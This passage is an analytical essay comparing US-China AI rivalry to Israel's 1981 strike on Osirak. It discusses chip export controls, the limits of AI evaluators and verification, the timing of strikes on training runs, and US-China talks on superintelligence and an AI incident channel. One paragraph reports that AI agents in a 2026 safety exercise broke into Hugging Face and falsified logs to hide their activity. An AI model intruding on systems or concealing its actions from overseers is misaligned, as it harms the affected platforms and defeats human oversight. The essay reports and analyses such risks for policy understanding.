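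Restricting supply gives some control over a rival's project, as it did with the French fuel. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200, a second-tier product, was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules four days earlier. The new restrictions also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power.

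But a data centre can run for years on the chips it already has, while a reactor uses up its fuel. A supplier that cuts off chips can therefore slow a project's growth but can't stop it the way France could have stopped Osirak by withholding fuel. China is also developing its own chips, though Bessent thought it was probably many years behind.

### Evaluators in place of inspectors

Evaluators are the closest counterparts in AI to the IAEA's inspectors. They test what a model can do, often before its developer releases it. They have one advantage over the inspectors because they can test a capability directly, for example by asking a model to find weaknesses in software and measuring how often it succeeds. The inspectors counted nuclear material and left others to work out what a country could make from it.

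An evaluator, however, depends on the developer for access and learns only about the model the developer presents. The IAEA was similarly limited to visiting declared sites. This mattered less for plutonium, because any uranium rods used to make it had to be irradiated in Osirak, which was a declared site. A very large training run likewise needs a large group of chips, so monitoring proposals concentrate on data centres. This check weakens as the number of chips needed falls.

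Hendrycks and colleagues want states to have some transparency into one another's data centres, but they list verification and the surveillance of rivals among the "wicked problems" of AI. Part of the difficulty is secrecy. An inspector could count Osirak's fuel elements without learning anything that France wanted to hide. Counting chips would be about as harmless, but would reveal little about how they were used. To find out whether the chips were training a forbidden model, an inspector would need to know something about the computation itself, which is what companies and governments most want to protect.

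The United States and China also have no one inside each other's AI projects comparable to the French technicians at Osirak. To change that, they would have to admit each other's experts to their most valuable projects or find people both trusted.

An AI project is harder to judge than Osirak in one respect, because AI developers don't always know what their own systems are doing. Iraq's engineers would have known whether they had put natural uranium into the core, so the inspectors needed only to discover what the operators already knew. A government could honestly assure a rival that its AI systems were under control and be wrong. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on models from the American company OpenAI and tried to hide their activity by falsifying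 logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### A deadline without a date

Israel treated Osirak's start-up as its deadline for attacking. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* attributes this to a fear that a later attack could cause a meltdown. The deadline was debatable, but it was tied to a physical event that other governments could anticipate.

For an AI project, the end of the training run might be a similar deadline. Before then, destroying the data centre could also destroy the unfinished work. Afterwards, the owner can copy the weights elsewhere, and an attacker would have to find every copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

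Osirak's fuel also survived the bombing, but Iraq could not copy it. A copy of an AI model works as well as the original. The owner would still need many chips to run the model at scale, so a later strike could limit its use for a while without destroying the model.

A rival would find it hard to know when a training run was about to end. Developers can extend a run, pause it or improve the model afterwards, and there is no equivalent of a reactor's fuel delivery to mark the final stage. The end of a run also does not mean that the model is dangerous. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike. Leaders who believe this have a reason to attack early, when the evidence is weakest.

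Israel did much the same because it thought its last chance to destroy the reactor would come before Iraq had a bomb. The last chance to stop a rival's AI project might come at an unknown time, so a nervous government could feel that the deadline was always close.

RAND has published an alternative called "AGI Rideout", in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new military uses of AI by its adversaries, so as to avoid disaster whoever is ahead. A government that expects to survive a rival's success has less reason to risk acting on uncertain intelligence, though resilience would do little to reassure anyone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive.

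### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun discussing some of these dangers. Berkowitz (2026) reported on 26 September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the White House expected the new dialogue to meet by November. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led a first round in the United States in September, and the two governments set the next for 27 November. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

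Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report such incidents, then agree on how serious one must be before they alert the other side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

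Such a channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither government would learn from it how far the other's projects had advanced, and a government preparing a secret bid for dominance would not report that bid as an incident.

After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit what either country may build.

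Trump and Xi have not defined what they are discussing either. According to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump said that they both wanted at least minimal safeguards but "did not get into definitions". His administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Under that usage, both countries already have superintelligence, so a warning not to build it would be meaningless. American diplomats caused similar confusion in 1979 when they told Italy that Iraq wanted a nuclear "capability".

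In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This more technical proposal may be his most useful. If American and Chinese evaluators measured models in the same way, their governments could begin to agree on which results should alarm them both, though shared tests would not reveal a hidden project.
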